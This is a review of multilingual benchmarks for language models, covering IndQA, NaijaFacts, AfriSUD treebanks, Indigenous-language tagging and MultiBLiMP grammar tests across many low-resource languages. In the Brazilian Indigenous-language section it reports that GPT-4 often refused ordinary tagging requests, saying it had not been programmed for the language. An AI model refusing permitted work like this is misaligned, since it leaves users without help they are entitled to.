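The researchers ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, and separately on the 792 culturally sensitive questions and the remaining 2,058. Compared with the full ranking, an average of 5.7 models per language changed places on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. They take this as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings, but chance would also produce a difference in that direction, because scores on the smaller group are noisier and it shares fewer items with the full set. In low-resource languages,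 the two figures were almost equal, at 3.7 and 3.3.

The name of the sensitive subset can also mislead, because its questions are mostly about American matters. A high score in Yorùbá shows that a model can answer such questions in Yorùbá, but it is almost no evidence of what the model knows about Yorùbá life. The culturally neutral questions are better for measuring command of a language, and measuring local knowledge requires new questions.

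### Questions written for the language or the place

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life, from food and law to literature and sport, in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A group of 261 Indian experts wrote the questions, along with ideal answers and a list of weighted criteria for each question. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the share of possible points earned, so an answer that meets criteria worth 6 of 10 points gets 60%. This scoring needs no correction for guessing.

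IndQA's questions differ from one language to the next, so OpenAI warns against comparing languages by their scores. A model may score lower in Odia than in Tamil because the Odia experts wrote harder questions. OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, which leaves room for improvement but biases comparisons with competitors against those models. For the same reason, a score of 35% doesn't mean that a model can answer only 35% of ordinary questions about India. IndQA is useful mainly for tracking one family of models over time.

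In *Large Language Models for Math Education in Low-Resource Languages*, Kishanthan, Thushalika and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the questions comparable without translating them. Native speakers with a strong mathematical background wrote each problem in Sinhala and in Tamil, and fluent speakers wrote it in English. The team checked that the three versions set the same task. Each language has 25 problems of each of six types, and four models attempted them without examples.

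GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.3% in English to 78.0% in Tamil. DeepSeek-V3 scored 94% in Sinhala and 90% in Tamil, while Gemini 2.5 did better in Tamil (96.0%) than in Sinhala (90.7%). Accuracy on simple arithmetic barely changed across languages. The largest drop was on optimisation problems, such as finding the rectangle of largest area for a given perimeter, where GPT-4o fell from 88% in English to 52% in Tamil. With 25 problems per type, that is 22 solved against 13, so the drop is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

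Every model lost accuracy on problems with mismatched units. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read "2 ms" as two milliseconds in English but as two seconds in Sinhala and Tamil. Its arithmetic was correct in all three languages, and the errors came from misreading the question. Poor translation can't be the cause, because there was no translation step. But these problems could come from a school anywhere, so they test mathematics in Tamil, not knowledge of Tamil life.

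### Missing facts and lost access

A wrong answer in Yorùbá may mean that the model never learned the fact, didn't understand the question, or couldn't express the answer. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. Native speakers at a Nigerian university wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and translated them into English. The team adapted each question to Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took the correct answers from official statistics. Eight models answered all 1,500 versions, and Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, judged the answers.

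| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá | Share kept in Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 53% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 56% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 56% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language. In English, accuracy is 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries, while asking the Nigeria questions in Yorùbá instead of English lowers it by only 9 points. The second drop is small in points because accuracy on Nigeria was already low in English. Proportionally, Yorùbá reduces the number of correct answers by almost half whichever country the question is about, and switching to Nigeria reduces it by about 60%. Knowledge still has the larger effect, but not three times larger.

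The two losses also seem to multiply. Models correctly answer about 40% as many questions on Nigeria as on the other countries, and about 55% as many in Yorùbá as in English. Multiplying both by their 50% accuracy on the US and UK questions in English gives 11%, close to the observed 11.2% on Nigerian questions in Yorùbá. This is what one would expect if a model must first have stored the fact and then retrieve it in the language of the question.

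The eight models behind this average differed widely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their English accuracy on American and British facts when asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. For the strongest models, language is almost no longer a barrier on this kind of question, but they still lack facts about Nigeria. No model scored above 31% on questions about Nigerian statistics in any language.

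To test whether models knew answers that they couldn't express, Afolabi and colleagues asked questions in the Nigerian languages and requested answers in English. Accuracy changed by +0.5 points in Pidgin, −0.9 in Hausa, −0.2 in Igbo and +1.9 in Yorùbá. This is unsurprising, because most answers are numbers, which take little skill to write in Yorùbá, and it may not hold for longer answers. The researchers infer that a model that fails in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact. But the questions were still in Yorùbá, so the experiment can't rule out that the model failed to understand them. They also ran it only on the Nigerian questions. The American and British ones would have been a better test, because they cover facts that the models give in English but not in Yorùbá.

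The questions also cover a very narrow range of facts. One survey report, published in 2025, supplies 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, and some models may have finished training before it appeared. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on the 2006 census, but only three questions draw on that census. Claude Opus 5 was also tested in English on all 54 African countries. It got 96% on culture and 98% on politics but only 26% on statistics, so it lacks knowledge of African statistics rather than of Africa in general.

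That may explain why another study came to the opposite conclusion. For *Afri-MCQA* (2026), native speakers wrote questions about everyday culture in 15 African languages, and models were limited mainly by how well they understood the language. On spoken questions from Nigeria, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.7% right in Hausa and 52.1% in Igbo. The Hausa and Igbo questions aren't the same, and recognising speech adds difficulty, so these two figures alone don't establish the cause. The two findings are still compatible. Models learn a good deal about African culture from English text, so language is the main remaining limit on those questions, while few models have learned the statistics in any language.

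### English inside, or shared concepts

Researchers disagree about how a model internally answers a Yorùbá question with a fact it learned from English text. On one view, the model turns the question into something close to English, works there and translates the result. Kishanthan and colleagues cite research that found signs of models routing other languages through English-centred processing, and other work in which performance differences appeared to result from internal translation. Their own results fit this view, since a model that first converts a Tamil problem into an English-like form should still manage simple sums but do worse on problems that depend on a subtle phrase or a unit. They present this as a hypothesis because they saw only the models' answers, not their internal workings.

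On the other view, a model's concepts are independent of language, and the model maps each language to and from them. A question about fertility would then activate the same concept whether asked in Hausa or English, and English would have an advantage only because the model has had more practice connecting English words to that concept.

Some evidence suggests that models share knowledge between languages in some way, rather than storing it separately for each one. Adelani and colleagues trained AfroXLMR-76L, a model with 559 million parameters, on 400,000 English inference examples and tested it on AfriXNLI. It averaged 65.7% in the African languages, slightly above GPT-4o, and scored 73.3% in Hausa without training on any Hausa inference examples. Its pretraining had included text in all 16 languages, which seems to be necessary, because similar models without that exposure did worse than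 GPT-4o. In the experiment on contamination through Arabic, models trained on Arabic versions of test questions also improved on the English originals, so transfer works in both directions.

This evidence fits both views. Whether a model stores shared concepts or translates internally into English, a skill learned in English should appear in Hausa, and better knowledge of Hausa should make that skill more reliable. The translate-test results also fit both views. GPT-4o scored nine points lower when NLLB-200 translated the questions into English, which may mean that GPT-4o doesn't need English at all, or only that its internal translation is better than NLLB-200's.

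The views differ more clearly where a language makes different distinctions from English. Yorùbá, for example, has one pronoun for "he" and "she" and separate words for older and younger siblings. If a model converts everything into something like English, it should tend to lose the sibling's relative age and invent a gender for the pronoun. If it works with concepts independent of any language, it should keep the age and leave the gender open. Questions translated from English rarely contain such distinctions, so IrokoBench is poorly suited to testing which view is right.

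## AfriSUD and MultiBLiMP: testing grammar directly

A model can get an IrokoBench question wrong because its Yorùbá is weak, its mathematics is weak, or it doesn't know a fact. A grammar test mostly removes the last two causes, because the sentence itself contains the answer, for example whether a verb is in the right form. The score then depends on how well the model knows the language and whether it can answer in the form the test expects.

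### Tags, heads and minimal pairs

Part-of-speech tagging gives each word in a sentence its class, such as noun or verb. Dependency parsing links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and names the relation between them. One word, the root, has no head. A treebank is a collection of sentences that people have annotated in this way. The next table shows a Wolof sentence from *AfriSUD*, a set of treebanks for nine African languages. It roughly means that people should ask for somebody called Karaa before the team goes under.

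| Word | Gloss | Tag | Head | Relation | Head if main verbs come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askan | people | noun | dañoo | subject | war |
| wi | the | determiner | Askan | determiner | Askan |
| dañoo | have | auxiliary | none | root | war |
| war | should | verb | dañoo | auxiliary's complement | none |
| a | to | particle | sàkku | underspecified | sàkku |
| sàkku | request | verb | dañoo | object | war |
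| ñu | they | pronoun | woo | subject | woo |
| woo | call | verb | sàkku | object | sàkku |
| Karaa | Karaa | proper noun | woo | object | woo |
| bala | before | conjunction | woo | modifier | diig |
| ñoo | they | auxiliary | bala | object | diig |
| diig | sink | verb | ñoo | auxiliary's complement | woo |
| . | | punctuation | dañoo | punctuation | war |

A model that tags *ñoo* as a pronoun and gets everything else right scores 12 out of 13, or 92.3%. For parsing, the unlabelled score is the share of words with the right head, and the labelled score also requires the right relation. A model that links *Karaa* to *woo* but labels the relation as a modifier gets credit for that word only on the unlabelled score.

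A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small point, and only one of them is grammatical. In one English pair, a points system either "acts" or "act" as a guide. The model passes if it prefers "acts". Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

### How AfriSUD was made

AfriSUD's nine languages are Hausa, Nigerian Pidgin (also called Naija), Wolof, Yorùbá, Efik, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, Runyankore and isiXhosa. The treebanks range from 464 sentences in isiXhosa to 1,491 in Swahili. Most of the text is news. The Runyankore sentences are translations. The Efik sentences come from school primers whose owner doesn't allow redistribution, so outsiders can't check the Efik results.

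Three native speakers worked on each language, one as coordinator and two as annotators. For Wolof, Yorùbá and Pidgin, which already had treebanks, the teams corrected analyses produced by a parser. The other teams started from scratch. Each team settled its disagreements by discussion, and a program then checked for malformed trees, such as those with two roots.

Four languages have enough sentences with two independent annotations to measure agreement. The annotators chose the same tag for 97.0% of words in Runyankore and 89.6% in Kinyarwanda. They agreed on both head and relation for 94.7% of words in Runyankore and 76.0% in Kinyarwanda.

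The team split each treebank into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing, which leaves about 93 test sentences in isiXhosa. Every language model got the same English prompt, with the sentence divided into numbered words, and had to return each word's dictionary form, tag, head and relation. The solved examples came from a reserved tenth of the data. For each number of examples, the team drew five different sets and averaged the results.

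### Prompted models against trained ones

The first table gives tagging accuracy with zero, one and five examples. The fine-tuned model is AfroXLMR-76L, the small multilingual model that also did well on IrokoBench's inference test.

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0 | 1 | 5 | GPT-5.2: 0 | 1 | 5 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | 88.9 | 90.3 | 91.8 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 92.6 |
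| Nigerian Pidgin | 85.7 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| Swahili | 85.7 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 92.3 |
| Runyankore | 84.2 | 83.4 | 84.9 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 | 86.8 |
| Efik | 79.7 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 66.0 | 84.9 |
| Kinyarwanda | 79.6 | 86.2 | 92.0 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 96.3 |
| Yorùbá | 77.0 | 79.3 | 84.8 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 83.5 | 91.8 |
| Hausa | 72.3 | 77.0 | 84.6 | 71.3 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 92.7 |
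| isiXhosa | 64.9 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 |
| Published average | 80.2 | 82.6 | 86.7 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 90.6 |

The published averages for the prompted models are 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than the plain means of the nine rows, but the difference doesn't affect any comparison here.

The second table gives the labelled parsing score. The best of the trained parsers was Stanza, a much older kind of system than a large language model.

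| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0 | 1 | 5 | GPT-5.2: 0 | 1 | 5 | Stanza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runyankore | 63.4 | 65.8 | 69.6 | 31.8 | 56.1 | 64.7 | 80.7 |
| Swahili | 56.8 | 64.2 | 68.6 | 18.1 | 56.6 | 66.6 | 84.6 |
| Wolof | 54.9 | 66.1 | 77.4 | 16.2 | 41.5 | 58.2 | 80.0 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 47.7 | 56.1 | 61.8 | 20.9 | 45.0 | 56.8 | 77.3 |
| Yorùbá | 47.1 | 54.4 | 65.0 | 19.1 | 46.1 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
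| Efik | 37.7 | 39.6 | 41.9 | 12.5 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 58.3 |
| isiXhosa | 28.9 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 16.7 | 29.1 | 36.9 | 77.1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 28.5 | 40.6 | 50.3 | 15.4 | 33.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| Hausa | 21.1 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 4.6 | 24.3 | 44.9 | 81.3 |
| Published average | 42.4 | 51.9 | 59.2 | 16.5 | 39.9 | 52.5 | 77.5 |

With five examples, Gemini is about four points behind the fine-tuned model on tagging but 18 points behind Stanza on parsing. Stanza reached 77.1 in isiXhosa after training on about 325 sentences, so training on a few hundred annotated sentences worked far better than a good prompt. Fine-tuning also helped Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose model, which went from 33.9 with five examples to 58.0 after training on all nine languages, close to Gemini's 59.2.

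Some of the tagging scores may reflect memorization, because seven of the treebanks take sentences from MasakhaPOS, a 2023 tagging dataset, and models may have been trained on its tags. The Efik text is a useful check because it isn't public. Gemini scored 79.7 in Efik without examples, close to its average, so memorization probably explains little of its performance. GPT-5.2 scored 55.9, 20 points below its average, so memorization may have raised its other scores, although the model may simply be weaker in Efik.

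### Conventions a model may not know

GPT-5.2's labelled score in Hausa rose from 4.6 to 44.9 when the model was given five solved sentences. Like the single example in the Maltese sentiment test, these must mostly have shown the model what kind of answer was required, in this case one that followed the annotators' way of analysing a sentence.

AfriSUD uses Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which treats an auxiliary as the head of its verb. The better-known Universal Dependencies scheme usually makes the main verb the head. The last column of the Wolof table gives an approximate analysis with the main verb as head. It agrees with the SUD heads for only 5 of the 13 items, so a model that parsed the sentence perfectly under the other scheme would get an unlabelled score of 38%. GPT-5.2 scored 37.8% zero-shot in Wolof and 65.9% with five examples. The match may be a coincidence,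 and the prompt did ask for SUD-style heads, but the comparison shows how much a difference in convention could lower a score.

Wrong labels lower scores further. Without examples, Gemini found the right head for 65% of the words in a possessive relation called *comp:poss* but never gave the right label, usually calling them objects or modifiers. The relation is common only in Kinyarwanda, and the prompt's guidance covers copulas, prepositions and auxiliaries but not possessives. With five examples, Gemini's labelled score for the relation rose only to 7.5%.

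AfriSUD describes a deeper difficulty with chains of auxiliaries, such as *don*, *dey* and *fit* before a verb in Nigerian Pidgin. Gemini tended to attach all the words in a chain to one head, while the treebank links each to the one before. This could mean that Gemini doesn't understand the construction, or only that it didn't follow the SUD convention of making each auxiliary the head of the next.

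The nine teams also followed different annotation conventions. Swahili annotators used the "underspecified" relation for 187 of every 1,000 words, while Yorùbá annotators never used it. The Efik team split the verb *emetem* ("you had cooked it") into three parts and tagged each one, while the isiXhosa team kept such verbs whole. A lower score in one language than in another is therefore weak evidence that a model knows that language less well.

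### Treebanks with only a test part

Most treebanks for very small languages are too small to split into training, development and test sets. Universal Dependencies publishes many treebanks of fewer than 10,000 words with only a test set. Researchers then can't train a baseline in the language, choose a prompt on development data, or take solved examples from anywhere but the test set.

Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with 12 Indigenous languages of Brazil in *Comparing LLM prompting with Cross-lingual transfer performance*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the tagging task and the list of 17 tags. For comparison, they trained XLM-R on tagged Portuguese or English text and applied it to the Brazilian languages without further training.

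GPT-4 often declined to answer, responding that it had not been programmed to understand the language. Adelani and colleagues therefore made a second test set that left out the sentences without a GPT-4 prediction. This removed 1,387 of 3,749 sentences (37%) in the 11 languages with counts for both sets. They reported results for XLM-R on both sets but for GPT-4 only on the smaller one.

If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, GPT-4's score on the full test is the share of sentences it answered times its accuracy on them. The "refusals wrong" column below gives this score, assuming answered and unanswered sentences are equally long. XLM-R is the version trained on Portuguese.

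| Language | Sentences | Answered by GPT-4 | GPT-4, answered only | GPT-4, refusals wrong | XLM-R, answered only | XLM-R, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karo | 674 | 172 | 27.7 | 7.1 | 19.8 | 14.9 |
| Bororo | 371 | 161 | 41.3 | 17.9 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Munduruku | 158 | 82 | 18.2 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 27.1 |
| Xavante | 148 | 128 | 36.5 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Makurap | 37 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 9.0 |
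| Average of all 12 | | | 33.8 | 23.8 | 25.7 | 27.1 |

GPT-4 beats XLM-R in 11 of the 12 languages when only the sentences it answered are counted. When refusals are counted as wrong, it wins in four and does worse on average. The published conclusion that GPT-4 was slightly better therefore depends on excluding refusals.

With the refused sentences dropped, GPT-4's accuracy on Karo covers only the quarter of sentences it answered. The selection also affected XLM-R, which did better on the remaining Karo sentences than on the full set but much worse on the remaining Munduruku ones. Adelani and colleagues had a sound reason for using the smaller set, since they wanted to test both models on the same sentences. Reporting the share of answered sentences beside the accuracy would have kept that advantage. It would also have given credit for refusing, since a user may prefer a refusal to a confident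 wrong answer.

GPT-4's errors suggest that it was relying on English. It tagged the Karo auxiliary *okay* as an interjection, and did the same with the Guajajara verb *oho*.

Later models do better in some Indigenous languages of the Americas, but far from all. *Measuring Linguistic Competence of LLMs on Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues, conference paper, March 2026) tested models in 13 of these languages. In one task, the models had to name a grammatical feature of a sentence, such as its tense. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 66% in Nahuatl, where guessing would get 27%, but no model got more than 29% in Bribri, where guessing would get 22%.

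In another task, the models filled a gap in a Spanish sentence, once with only the Spanish and once with a translation in the Indigenous language beside it. The Spanish-only version served as a control, so any gain from the translation must come from understanding it. The translation raised Gemini's score by 45 points in Quechua and 42 in Guarani, but gave no reliable gain in Asháninka, Chatino or Rarámuri.

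### Scoring by sentence probability

Minimal pairs avoid refusals and annotation schemes if the researcher never asks the model a question. A language model gives a probability to each next word (strictly, each token) of a text, so it also gives one to a whole sentence:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …

The researcher computes this value for both sentences of a pair, and the model is right if the grammatical one has the higher value. In the English pair, the first words are the same and cancel out, so the result depends on how much likelier "acts" is than "act" after "the points system", and how likely the rest of the sentence is after each. Unlike MELABench's likelihood scoring, this method needs no instruction or set of labels.

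MultiBLiMP applies this method to 101 languages, including dead ones such as Hittite and Gothic. Each pair consists of a sentence from a Universal Dependencies treebank and a copy with one word changed to a wrong form, using a database of word forms. All the pairs test agreement between a subject and its verb or participle in number, person or gender. The number of pairs ranges from 7 in Gujarati to 4,615 in Old Russian, with 705 in Wolof.

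### A cue in the target language

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared four ways of running the test on six families of open models. In the first three, they scored each sentence alone, after an English cue naming its language, or after the same cue in that language (for German, "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch"). In the fourth, they asked the models which of the two sentences was correct. The averages below are for the largest model in each family and weight every language equally.

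| Method | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| English cue | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Cue in the target language | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Asking outright | 70.1 | 69.6 |

For instruction-tuned models of all sizes, the cue in the target language raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points in the 36 languages with the least text. The average gain was 2.8 points in the 23 of these languages that had a full translation of the cue. The gain was close to zero for languages with plenty of web text.

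Chen and Jumelet conclude that the cue brings out knowledge of low-resource languages that models don't show when given only the bare sentence. That is plausible, but the English cue produced about four-fifths of the average gain. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from naming the language, which could help a model distinguish Karelian from its close relative Finnish, for instance. The test of the target language is also imperfect, because one language model wrote the cues and another checked them, and speakers might have written better ones.

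Asking the models directly gave much less consistent results. On the same pairs, instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 79.2 by probability and 57.3 when asked, while Gemma 4 31B scored 76.1 and 82.3. A researcher who only asked would have concluded that Llama hardly knows the grammar of these languages.

Instruction tuning seems to weaken the models' preference for correct forms. Gemma 4 31B preferred "acts" in the English pair before tuning and "act" after it, and it lost 9.5 points on average across the languages. Chen and Jumelet treat such losses as damage to grammatical ability. However, some of the loss may come from scoring the tuned models in a chat format, where a bare sentence is unusual.

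The amount of web text mattered far more than any cue. Given the sentence alone, the pretrained models averaged 97.9% in the seven languages with the most text and 65.3% in the 36 with the least. Scores varied widely among those 36. Gemma 4 31B scored 89.5% in Wolof and 78.8% in Komi-Zyrian, the larger relative of Komi-Yazva, but 44.2% in Karo.

### What a preference for the right form leaves out

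Even without an instruction, a model may favour a form because it is more common or shorter, whatever the subject of the sentence. In Kaapor, with 13 pairs, 22 of the 23 pretrained models scored exactly 46.2%. The most likely cause is a shared preference for certain forms, as with the identical sentiment scores in Maltese. In Tupinambá, with nine pairs, most scored zero or one. Languages with so few pairs count as much in the average as Old Russian does.

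Memorization can also raise scores. Gemma 3 27B scored 92.6% in Ancient Hebrew but 59.3% in Gothic, although Chen and Jumelet class both among the languages with the least web text. Most surviving Ancient Hebrew text is in the Hebrew Bible, so the model may have memorized the verses, as in the Gospel of John test.

Agreement is also only a small part of grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words like English "ever" that need a negative or a similar context. On average, six models got 66.7% of its Icelandic pairs right, compared with 86.4% on MultiBLiMP, though the 66.7% is based on only 47 pairs. In Greek, they got 87.5% right on BLiMPPI and 98.6% on MultiBLiMP.

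The sentences in MultiBLiMP come from real texts, unlike those in tests that fill templates from word lists. But a program made every wrong version by changing one ending, and people who write a language badly make many other mistakes. The test can't detect wrong word choice, stilted phrasing or a reply that misses the point.

A high score also does not mean that a model is useful. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test fairly simple because Goldfish models, which have only 125 million parameters, average 95.8% in European languages. In Icelandic, a Goldfish model scored 98.4% and Llama 70B scored 91.0%. But each Goldfish model learns from text in a single language and is not trained to follow instructions, so an Icelander who wanted a letter written or a form explained would still have to use the larger model.
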